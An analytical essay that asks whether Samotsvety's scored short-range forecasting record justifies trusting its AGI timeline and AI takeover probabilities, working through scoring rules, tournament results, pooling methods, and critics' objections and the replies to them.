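# Does Samotsvety's forecasting track record transfer to AGI questions?

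## Samotsvety's record and its AGI forecasts

Samotsvety Forecasting is a group that estimates the probabilities of future events, for fun and for paying clients. It became known for winning team competitions on INFER, a public forecasting platform that supplied US government policymakers with estimates about technology and geopolitics. In September 2022 and January 2023, the group published probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of human work. The 2022 forecasts also covered misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones take power from humanity.

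These numbers attract interest partly because Samotsvety produced them. Its track record, meaning its scored results on questions whose answers are now known, is unusually good. But the AGI questions differ from the scored ones in subject, and even more in time span. How much the record should count therefore depends on transfer, or how well measured skill on one kind of question predicts skill on another.

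### The group and the platforms

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started the group by forecasting as a team on INFER, then called Foretell. According to Samotsvety, they then invited people with strong records and sensible written comments, mostly from Good Judgment Open and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and in which concern about AI risk is common. The group lists sixteen members, including a doctoral student in machine learning, a philosopher and a former public health doctor. Eight of them are superforecasters, people whom Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment project or its successor company certified for accuracy on short-range questions.

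The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched Foretell in 2020. The University of Maryland later ran it as INFER, and the research organisation RAND took it over in 2024. The programme has since closed, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative keeps the final standings in a read-only archive. Good Judgment Open is a public site, and the Good Judgment company picks new superforecasters from its best users. Metaculus is another public site that runs its own tournaments. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes its logarithmic scoring rule, in which higher is better. Its results therefore do not convert into the scores of the other two.

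### How the scores work

INFER and Good Judgment Open both use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes this scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 1. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. One INFER question asked whether the chipmaker Nvidia would acquire the chip designer Arm by 31 March 2022. The deal collapsed that February, so a forecaster who had said 20% would score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and one who had said 70% would score 0.49.

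Some sites add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. In Mr Honner's *The Brier Score* (2023), a 70% forecast of rain followed by rain therefore scores 0.18 instead of 0.09. Good Judgment Open seems to use the doubled version. The median scores it reports alongside those of Samotsvety's members range from 0.246 to 0.372, and without doubling, those scores would mean the typical user did about as well as someone who always forecasts 50%, or worse.

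A raw Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were. The relative Brier score adjusts for this by subtracting the crowd's score on the same questions, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd had said 50% on Nvidia and Arm, the forecaster at 20% would have a relative score of 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) says good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or lower.

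INFER summed these relative scores across questions rather than averaging them. Sempere and Lawsen describe the rule as a sum, and *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes each resolved question as moving a team's cumulative score. Samotsvety's 2021 score of −3.259 also could not be an average, because an average gap between two Brier scores cannot fall below −1 on the single scale or −2 on the doubled one. The total therefore rewards answering more questions as well as accuracy. A forecaster with an edge of 0.05 per question reaches −0.5 after ten questions and −3.0 after sixty.

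Making more forecasts does not help someone who is worse than the crowd. One user in the RAND Forecasting Initiative records finished the 2021 season at +1.317, in 328th place out of 397. Sempere and Lawsen prove a partial exception. If the platform compares a forecaster with the average of other people's scores, copying the crowd's mean forecast never loses and usually gains. Suppose two people say 20% and 60% and the event does not happen. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.36 (lower is better), which average 0.20, while someone who copied their mean of 40% gets 0.16.

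Sempere and Lawsen also found that INFER's scoring rule rewarded exaggeration on questions that could resolve early. INFER weighted scores by the share of a question's life during which a forecaster had a live forecast, and early resolution shortened that life. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise resolves "no" after a year, the best opening forecast under this rule is about 74%. They quote Yagudin's comment on an antitrust question that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would arrive only years later, when he would no longer care. Sempere, his teammate, added in a footnote that he did not share this attitude to the same extent.

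In the paper's worked examples, the distortion amounts to roughly 10 to 20% of the score, which is not trivial compared with an edge of 0.05. But it arises only when an event can settle the question early, and rival teams had the same incentive to exaggerate. Most of the questions in Lifland's published scores are about statistics due on a fixed date, where exaggerating does not improve the score.

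### The results

In the 2020 season, Samotsvety came first among INFER's teams with a relative score of −0.912, and the runner-up scored −0.062. In the 2021 season, it scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for INFER's "Pro Forecasters", a selected group. The team then consisted of its three founders. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) does not explain how members' forecasts combine into a team score, so it is hard to say how much of the margin came from answering more questions.

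The 2021 totals have also changed. In September 2022, the group's page gave −2.43 for Samotsvety and −1.039 for the runner-up, presumably because some questions had yet to resolve. The often-repeated claim that the team was about twice as good as the next best comes from those figures. Samotsvety's front page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander making this claim and calling the margin "absolutely obscene". The lead is real, but the ratio between the scores means little because zero on this scale is just the level of the crowd. In 2020, the same ratio was fifteen to one.

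Individual places on INFER are a separate matter. The founders finished 5th, 6th and 7th in the 2020 season, when the platform ranked 152 forecasters. In 2021, with 397 ranked, members took 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th. (Lifland's own entry on the same page has him first in both seasons, which does not fit the 2020 places. The platform may have recalculated them.)

Lifland's scores on single questions give some idea of how noisy these totals are. Twenty of his questions that ended in January and February 2022, as listed by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, add up to about −1.23, or −0.06 per question, which is a good forecaster's average. Twenty from the 2020 season add up to only −0.29. In that second set, one question on funding for facial recognition companies improved his score by 0.27, and one on visas for Chinese nationals worsened it by 0.22. Each of those changes is several times the size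 of the runner-up team's score for the whole 2020 season. The 2021 win is better evidence because the total was larger and the margin wider.

Individual members' scores on Good Judgment Open provide a second line of evidence. Twelve members report their Brier score alongside the median user's, and all twelve beat the median. The ratio of their score to the median ranges from 0.63 (Jonathan Mann) to 0.82. Yagudin's is 0.67, meaning his squared error was about two thirds of the median user's, while Sempere's is 0.71 and Lifland's is 0.76. These scores are averages, so answering more questions does not inflate them, and the doubled scale cancels out of the ratios. However, the group recruited people largely because they had scores like these, and luck as well as skill will have contributed to some of those scores.

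On Metaculus, Lifland came second in a 2021 tournament with *The Economist* and first in the Salk Tournament. Pablo Stafforini won the Road to Recovery tournament and placed third and first in two Li Wenliang tournaments. Such placings are weaker evidence of skill than long-run averages, for reasons that Gregory Lewis, another member, explained in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* (2020) using his own results on Good Judgment Open. His rank across small sets of questions ranged from the top 0.1% to around the 60th percentile. In his best set, he was closer to the right answer than the crowd on all of about a dozen questions, which he attributed partly to luck.

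CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes the platform's design. Experts proposed scenarios three to seven years ahead, and forecasters then predicted only "metrics", measurable signs of those scenarios due within three to 18 months. Lifland's questions in the RAND Forecasting Initiative records fit this description. They cover US trade with China, venture funding, visas, clashes in the South China Sea, export controls and the invasion of Ukraine. AI comes up often, but in questions about the number of papers, job postings and news articles. None of the forty questions discussed here was about what an AI system would be able to do.

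### The September 2022 forecasts

A reader asked for the group's views on AI, and the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, separately requested forecasts on three questions. Lifland then surveyed the group, and eleven members answered. To reduce worries about in-group bias, he also pooled the answers of the five who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

| Question | All eleven | Subgroup of five | Range |
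|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The forecasts in the first two rows are conditional on no other catastrophe coming first, but the AGI forecasts are not. The AGI forecasts use the FTX Foundation's economic definition of AGI as AI systems that transform the world about as profoundly as cheap AI able to substitute fully for human labour would.

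Lifland pooled the answers by dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose five people say 3%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 91.5%. Dropping the 3% and the 91.5% leaves odds of 1/9, 3/7 and 3/2. Their product is 1/14, and the cube root of that is about 0.415. This corresponds to a probability of 0.415/1.415, or about 29%. The ordinary average of the same three forecasts is 33%.

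The pooled 25% for takeover therefore combines widely different estimates. Members with similar scores on short-range questions could differ by a factor of thirty on this one, so those scores evidently did not determine their views on it. The subgroup differed from the full group mainly on danger, giving a slightly higher probability of AGI by 2100 but only a little over half the probability of takeover. With only five people in the subgroup (three, if Lifland trimmed their forecasts as he did the full group's), this difference is suggestive at best. He published no rationales from the other forecasters, for lack of time.

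### The January 2023 update

The research group Epoch then asked for new figures for its review of published AI timelines. Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, reported that eight forecasters gave AGI a mean probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Pooling the forecasts by odds changes these figures by no more than a percentage point. Individual forecasts for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. The mean year by which forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance was 2041, with individual dates from 2034 to 2060. Two late dates make the mean later than the median, which is 2038.

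AGI now had a different definition: a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human participants try to show that they are human. The humans had to be in the top 5% for answering knowledge questions and have access to experts. The AI would pass if at least half of the judges found it more human than at least a third of the human participants. Yagudin and colleagues told forecasters to apply this definition "in spirit". A commenter objected that judges might still find ways to unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy, and that an AI that passed might have little economic effect because of regulation or cost.

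The two rounds are hard to compare for this reason, but the forecasts changed a lot between them. In September the group had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Four months later its mean date for a 50% chance was 2041. Yagudin and colleagues called the earlier figures "a bit lower" and attributed none of the change to the new definition. They cited more time to think, direct use of the latest AI systems, and a shift away from priors based on simple statistical rules towards picturing AI progress year by year. They also said the 2030 figure depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which is at least the kind of question on which members had been scored.

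Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and in 2022 about five had some expertise in AI. Yagudin and colleagues said in a note to the 2023 figures that the group's track record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. A reader asked whether the group also made short-term forecasts about AI, which would help in judging the long-term ones. Yagudin replied that he had written down some loose expectations about the next generation of language models but did not intend to share them on the forum. In the same note, Yagudin and colleagues warned that members who find AI important or interesting may have been more likely to join the exercise. Nearly the same people took part in both rounds, so any such bias would probably affect the 2022 figures too.

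## The case for giving the forecasts weight

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2100 in time to act on it, so anyone deciding whether to rely on one has to judge the forecasters by other evidence. Samotsvety at least has a scored record. Jason Matheny, who was running RAND at the time, told the news site Vox that he admired the group's accuracy and its commitment to scoring itself, which he called "really rare institutionally". (The remark appears in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, the group's own collection of its press coverage.)

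### Tournaments as a test of judgment

Scott Alexander made the argument from tournaments in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), posted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in the third week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He wrote that if the point of tournaments is to "figure out who you can trust", the answer was Samotsvety. He wanted to know whether to leave the city in case of nuclear war. Eight forecasters had put the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month at 24 in a million, and lower for San Francisco. These estimates reassured him that he had been right to turn down a friend's offer of a refuge in rural northern California.

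That is a more modest use of the record than deferring to the group about AGI. It concerned geopolitics over a single month, although the scored questions could hardly test anyone's skill at estimating risks that small.

Tournament results also overstate the winners' skill. *Who Predicted 2023?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) reports that five of the 15 top scorers in Alexander's yearly forecasting contest for 2022 entered again and on average landed in the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that the rest of their success is luck. Samotsvety's record is stronger evidence of skill than a single win, because the group won two INFER seasons in a row and most of its members have good averages elsewhere.

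### Habits that apply to any subject

The argument applies to AGI only if tournaments measure something general. Alexander explains most fully what that might be in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a client asking whether Joe Biden will be impeached, and Samotsvety answering 17%. The number is well calibrated, meaning that events the group gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. It is close to what prediction markets, experts and other superforecasters would reach independently, and it changes by a sensible amount when relevant news arrives. An oil trader who used it would do better over the long run than one who guessed. These properties have little to do with impeachment in particular. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, likewise listed Samotsvety among organisations trying to forecast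 world events with "generalizable methods".

Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than probabilities about impeachment, but argues that a percentage is still the clearest way to report a weak opinion. That seems right, but it supports giving numbers in general more than it supports any particular number. AI risk forecasts also lack one of the properties he lists, since superforecasters outside Samotsvety arrived at far lower figures.

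One of these habits, using base rates (how often similar things have happened before), can be applied to AGI. According to Yagudin and colleagues, some members in 2023 still gave substantial weight to rules such as Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year without AGI as a failed trial. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m trials will succeed. Counting from 1956, the usual date for the birth of AI research, gives 67 failures by the end of 2022. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 28/(67 + 28 + 1), or 29%.

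This version of the rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, which is far too high for AI. A refined version, which Epoch AI included in its review of timelines, gives only an 11% chance by 2050. Samotsvety's mean was 63%, so base rates account for less than half of that figure, and the rest comes from direct judgment about how AI will progress. Epoch AI thought the group's shift towards such judgment was a large factor in its shorter 2023 timelines. This somewhat weakens the argument from general forecasting habits, because picturing AI progress year by year depends more on knowledge of AI. Estimating the chance of a conflict over Taiwan is closer to the group's usual work, and the forecasters thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely without one.

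Pooling forecasts is another habit that should work on any subject. Alexander's 2022 post summarises a review by Arb Research, which Yagudin runs, of how forecasters compare with experts. In the best-known comparison, the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts beat US intelligence analysts, while a plain average of its forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. How forecasts are pooled can evidently matter as much as who makes them. Alexander saw no clear winner across the thirteen other studies in the review. Pooling helps most when people make different mistakes, but Samotsvety's members had prepared for the AI questions together.

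### What the forecasters knew about AI

Samotsvety's forecasters prepared mainly with Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report is about whether capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation might seek power over people. Most of the forecasters had read or skimmed it, and the group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings.

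Only a few Samotsvety members have some AI expertise of their own. Lifland had worked on adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) in his last year as an undergraduate, and then worked at Ought, an organisation applying AI to open-ended reasoning. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists Alex Lyzhov, a doctoral student in machine learning who forecasts mainly on AI. Their expertise is modest compared with that of people who build AI systems, but greater than that of most forecasters.

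Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism" about Carlsmith's report, but almost all the members gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. This moved his view somewhat. The forecasts are probably the best evidence that the reading mattered, since people chosen largely for accuracy took the argument more seriously than Lifland had predicted. The strength of this evidence depends on whether they had met equally good arguments on the other side. By 2023 the group was discussing how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments it encountered.

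The members' takeover forecasts were far apart, so their discussions do not seem to have produced much conformity. Lifland told a reader that he might have worried about herding if the range had been too small. Yagudin added that even one person's estimate can move a lot on questions like this. Carlsmith had written that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

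### Lifland's ranking of whom to trust

In the post that presented Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts, Lifland ranked the views on AI risk he gives most weight, to the extent that he defers to anyone. He put first the views of individuals who seem to have great judgment and have spent a great deal of time forecasting this risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra forecast AI's arrival by comparing the computing power it might need with that of biological brains and evolution. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts came second, and pooled forecasts from superforecasters third. He put AI experts who have good judgment but have not studied the question at length fourth, although he was least sure about them and could imagine moving them up to second.

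Lifland ranks Cotra and Carlsmith above Samotsvety, which won two seasons on INFER, even though he cites no tournament results for either of them. His ranking depends less on track record than one might expect, and heavily on time spent on the question. Someone who accepts his reasoning should therefore give Samotsvety weight for both its record and its reading, and give less to a group with the same record that had read nothing on the question.

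Lifland gives little weight to Metaculus on AI, mainly because its users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account rather than from a selected group.

He discounts surveys of AI researchers because most respondents do not regard forecasting very powerful AI as part of their job, and because their answers contradict each other. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of published AI researchers with similar contradictions. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. In an earlier round, in 2022, respondents expected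 AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Yagudin, a member of the group, was less dismissive. He told a reader that a survey of language-processing researchers had moved him somewhat towards later dates and lower risk.

### Samotsvety against the superforecasters

Lifland admitted that he was biased in ranking Samotsvety above the superforecasters, but said he was fairly confident from experience. When a reader asked whether he meant on AI or in general, he said in general, though probably especially on AI. As evidence, he said that he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places on INFER, and that no superforecaster had done better. He also gave two cases in which he had said beforehand that a pooled superforecaster estimate looked wrong.

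The superforecasters gave the invasion of Ukraine a 16% chance and Lifland gave it 45%, which would give them Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.30 on that question. For the Delta wave of Covid, the superforecasters gave a 14% chance that a seven-day figure for cases would pass 140,000 and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000. Lifland thought the 2% was "crazy low", but cases never reached 210,000, so the superforecasters would have scored very well on that part. Lifland himself called the example weak evidence.

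One reader objected that looking only at cases where a group was obviously wrong makes it easy to find errors, even for an elite group, and that a fair test would use questions chosen in advance. The reader had also found the Covid question very easy at the time, and first took this as a sign that the superforecasters had not been trying. The reader later attributed this to their own knowledge of the British outbreak, which was one of the best available precedents. That explanation supports Lifland's broader view that subject knowledge matters, because it helps a forecaster pick the right reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a starting probability.

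A superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes do not seem to try as hard as they could and have little incentive to study every question deeply. The same person thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group but noted that it lacked the diversity and more sophisticated pooling algorithms of Metaculus and Good Judgment. Lifland agreed that questions chosen in advance would make a better test, and said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, the superforecasters and any other interested teams.

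No such tournament seems to have taken place. The closest is Alexander's contest for 2023, which had fifty questions and about 3,300 entrants in its main round. Samotsvety scored in the 98th percentile. The median of the 56 superforecasters who entered was in the 70th, and their pooled forecast was above the 95th, less than three percentile points behind Samotsvety.

There are reasons not to rely on this result. One Samotsvety member made the forecasts and checked them with the others. The group also submitted its answers later, so Astral Codex Ten had to trust that they dated from January 2023. Entrants in the main round could spend at most five minutes on a question, and Alexander does not say whether Samotsvety kept to that limit. Metaculus did better than Samotsvety, scoring in the 99.5th percentile. This does not refute Lifland's complaint about Metaculus, which concerned the effort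 its users put into AI questions, but his low ranking of the platform now depends entirely on that complaint.

### Who has relied on the record

The record has mattered most in arguments about how dangerous AI is. The forum post *tetlock on low ai xrisk* cited the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a much lower chance of human extinction from AI than the median AI expert did. The post argued that everyone should revise their views because superforecasters had beaten experts in Tetlock's earlier research. One commenter replied that Samotsvety, which had an excellent record on "domain-relevant questions", put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at 25%. Calling the questions "domain-relevant" is generous, since the AI questions in Lifland's published scores did not concern what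 AI systems could do.

Both sides in this exchange argued from track records, so trusting proven forecasters could not settle the disagreement. The commenter also had to claim that Samotsvety's record was better than the median superforecaster's, but conceded that Tetlock's team might have picked better-than-median forecasters too.

Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted five judgment-based forecasts by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated on this problem. On average, they gave Samotsvety 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra 0.17, Karnofsky 0.12 and a survey of AI researchers 0.08. Epoch AI attributed the high weights for Samotsvety and Metaculus to the staff's familiarity with both and trust in their forecasting ability. The staff were not complete outsiders, as Yagudin had commented on the review. Only two of the eight shared Lifland's preference for Cotra over Samotsvety.

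80,000 Hours was more guarded. It credited the group with an "extremely good" record and more knowledge of AI than the XPT's superforecasters, but considered its members' interest in AI a source of bias and found none of the forecasts it reviewed especially reliable. When the *New York Times* described Lifland's part in a later attempt to predict the next wave of AI, it introduced him as an AI researcher with a record of accurately forecasting world events.

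### What the case needs to be true

Epoch AI's weights add up to one, so Samotsvety's 0.40 measures trust relative to four other sources. A reader could accept that weight and still think all five sources were poor. The case for Samotsvety is also comparative, since it requires that people with Samotsvety's record and reading come closer to the truth about AGI, on average, than superforecasters, Metaculus users or surveyed researchers. Someone who has to make plans that depend on AGI has a reason to use the best forecast available, even if it is not very good.

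The forecasts could still be inaccurate. In Alexander's contest, answering 50% to every question would have slightly beaten the average score, so a forecaster could do better than average while knowing very little. Lifland asked readers not to overestimate the precision of the group's figures and to treat them as a few data points among many. His own estimate of the chance of AI takeover by 2100 was 35%, but he said further reflection could move it to anywhere between 10% and 90%.

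## The objection that the skill does not carry over, and the replies

The case for trusting Samotsvety on AGI assumes that people who forecast well over months also forecast better than others over decades. Critics, including some of the group's own members, doubt this.

### Transfer as a correlation

The dispute is over how strongly skill on short-range questions correlates with skill on long-range questions about AI. Let r be that correlation, with each skill measured in standard deviations from the average forecaster. If the relationship is linear and both skills are normally distributed, we should expect someone 2 standard deviations above average on short-range questions to be 2r standard deviations above average on AI. If r is 0.5, that is 1 standard deviation, or about the 84th percentile, and the person would be better on AI than a randomly chosen forecaster about 78% of the time.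 If r is 0.1, it is 0.2 standard deviations, or about the 58th percentile, and the person would be better about 56% of the time.

So even a small r gives some reason, though a weak one, to prefer Samotsvety to an average forecaster we know nothing else about. A modest difference in knowledge of AI could easily outweigh it.

Nobody has measured r for questions like the date of AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports "limited evidence" that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike past ones. 80,000 Hours warned that skill at near-term forecasting "could fail to generalise" to distant and radically new events. It made this point about Metaculus and the XPT's superforecasters as well as Samotsvety, so the objection applies equally to forecasters who think AGI is far off.

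Samotsvety's co-founder Nuño Sempere raises similar doubts in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), written with early input from Yagudin. He points out that long-range questions offer few chances to learn from mistakes. Short-range forecasters may also pick up habits that hurt them over longer periods, such as expecting little to change. For example, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, then until it happens, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. There is an even chance that the catastrophe won't happen for at least 34 years.

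On some questions, r could therefore be negative. But a habit of predicting no change would make people underestimate AI, so it does not explain why Samotsvety's numbers are high. The worry applies more naturally to the XPT's superforecasters, who expected less from AI than Samotsvety did.

Sempere describes weighting people's long-range forecasts by their short-range accuracy as a "Faustian bargain". He allows that someone might accept the bargain if their other methods were bad enough. He was also unimpressed by the alternatives, including think-tank reports and deferring to prominent intellectuals.

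### The election forecaster and the aliens

The best-known version of the objection is about forecasts of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on these forecasts, though they do not object to private decision-makers using them.

Critics say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by using past cases (as a car insurer does), by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by relying on personal judgment. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from theory, for example, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, which leaves personal judgment. The forecaster is then asking people to trust the number because of a good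 record on other questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the objection by imagining someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. The record would not make anyone take the prediction more seriously, because an alien landing has too little in common with an election. They think extinction from AI is similarly unlike anything on which forecasters have been tested.

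The example is persuasive partly because an alien landing is so improbable, and partly because the forecaster gives no evidence. If the same person predicted a ceasefire, most people would pay some attention, even though a ceasefire also differs from an election. Narayanan and Kapoor say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. AGI seems to fall between the alien landing and the ceasefire, since nobody had built it when Samotsvety made its forecasts, but companies were trying to and outsiders could follow their progress. Samotsvety's members had also studied the subject. However, Narayanan and Kapoor most want forecasters to give explanations that others can check, and the group published no individual rationales with its 2022 forecasts.

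Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about long horizons, because researchers can reward people for predicting each other's forecasts without waiting for the outcome. This method, called reciprocal scoring, did as well as ordinary scoring in tests such as predicting the effects of Covid policies. But it only helps if forecasters can get closer to the truth by working harder, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they can do so when predicting extinction from AI.

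### Rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records cannot show whether someone overestimates the probability of very unlikely outcomes, or tail risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but it would take an enormous number of questions to show this.

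Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. F and G differ only when the true probability p is below 0.01. On such a question, F's expected lead is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99).

Integrating this from 0 to 0.01 gives F an average lead of about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025, over all questions. Luck affects individual scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which falls to 0.000025 only when N reaches 160 million. Their own estimate of N is on the order of a hundred million, or a trillion with the Brier score.

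These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Tournaments usually compare people on the same questions, which cancels out most of the luck because F and G get identical scores 99% of the time. The variance of the difference between their scores is then only about 0.000025 per question. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the expected lead of 0.000025N must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the lead, √(0.000025N), so N must be about 108,000. With the Brier score, N is about 80,000.

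No human forecaster has a record of 108,000 questions, and the result would depend on very few events. About 1,100 of the questions would have true probabilities below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. A test of only such questions would need about 1,100 of them, which is more realistic. But if G's minimum were one in a million, a test of only questions below that level would need about eleven million.

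So the argument is sound for tail risks, but Samotsvety's 25% for takeover and 31% for AGI by 2030 are not tail forecasts. If a forecaster wrongly gives 25% to very unlikely events, the error soon shows if the questions resolve. If 25% were right, the chance that none of twenty independent events would happen is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Each event that didn't happen would also add about 0.06 to the forecaster's Brier score, which is more than a good forecaster's usual lead over the crowd.

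Samotsvety's members therefore cannot be in the habit of making that mistake. They could still make it about AI alone, since none of the questions they were scored on involved anything like an AI takeover. But that is the same problem as the election forecaster's, and no scoring rule would fix it. The rare-event calculation adds little to the alien example as an objection to Samotsvety.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages people to choose the high end of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. This matters less for Samotsvety, whose record comes mostly from platforms that use the Brier score, where the penalty is limited.

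### Whether an AGI date counts as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor are more positive about forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on capability tests or economic effects, than about forecasts of extinction. They accept that someone who has predicted past milestones well is likely to predict future ones well, because these events are neither unique nor rare. Samotsvety's takeover forecast clearly belongs with the extinction forecasts. Its forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to classify.

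Giving a date for AGI treats it as a milestone, which Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) dispute in *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that its builders had succeeded. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

Kapoor and Narayanan find fault with every kind of AGI definition. They argue that AI's effects on the world, the basis of Samotsvety's 2022 economic definition, depend on how widely people adopt AI as well as on the AI itself, and they expect adoption to take decades. The 2023 definition, a Turing test, is based on behaviour and so is easier to check, but they say AI systems can pass such tests without having the abilities the tests are supposed to detect. For example, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance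 of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, with parity defined by performance in exams. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak for the answer to matter much.

Even if AGI does have sudden effects, the lack of an agreed definition can still be a problem for Samotsvety's forecasts. Sempere reports that Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Forecasters can either accept that they are talking about slightly different things or spend a great deal of effort on a precise definition, and Sempere finds neither option attractive. One compromise, which he credits to CSET, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index.

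Samotsvety mostly accepted the imprecision when it told members to apply the Turing-test definition "in spirit". The commenter who had criticised the definition called this fair enough, but still thought that economic impact and danger might arrive at different times, and suggested forecasting economic growth instead, or the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of any previous year's. Sempere replied that economic output misses much of the value created by things like Wikipedia.

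Applying a definition "in spirit" avoids technicalities, but it makes the forecasts less like the questions on which members earned their record, such as INFER's, which had agreed answers. The range of 20% to 40% for AGI by 2030 could partly reflect different ideas of what AGI is, and people may still disagree in 2030 about who was right.

Even if an AGI date counts as a milestone, Narayanan and Kapoor's concession applies to forecasters who have predicted AI milestones before, but Samotsvety's published results include very few such predictions.

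### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman took part in Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts and worked at Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, so she was not a neutral party. She also has a strong record of her own, ranking fifth on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Molly Hickman*.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that people understand very differently. Hickman also thinks a lack of close precedents is no reason to stop forecasting, since governments have to think about nuclear escalation, which has few precedents too.

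Her main example is a disagreement between someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and someone who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. The two therefore also disagree about what will happen before any catastrophe, and that disagreement can be settled by seeing what happens.

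The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, with a one-in-a-thousand risk if one happens, implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the sceptic claimed. The inconsistency is presumably an accident, but it supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible". *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* (Hickman, 2025) takes up the idea of using "if this, then that" forecasts to make vague views easier to examine.

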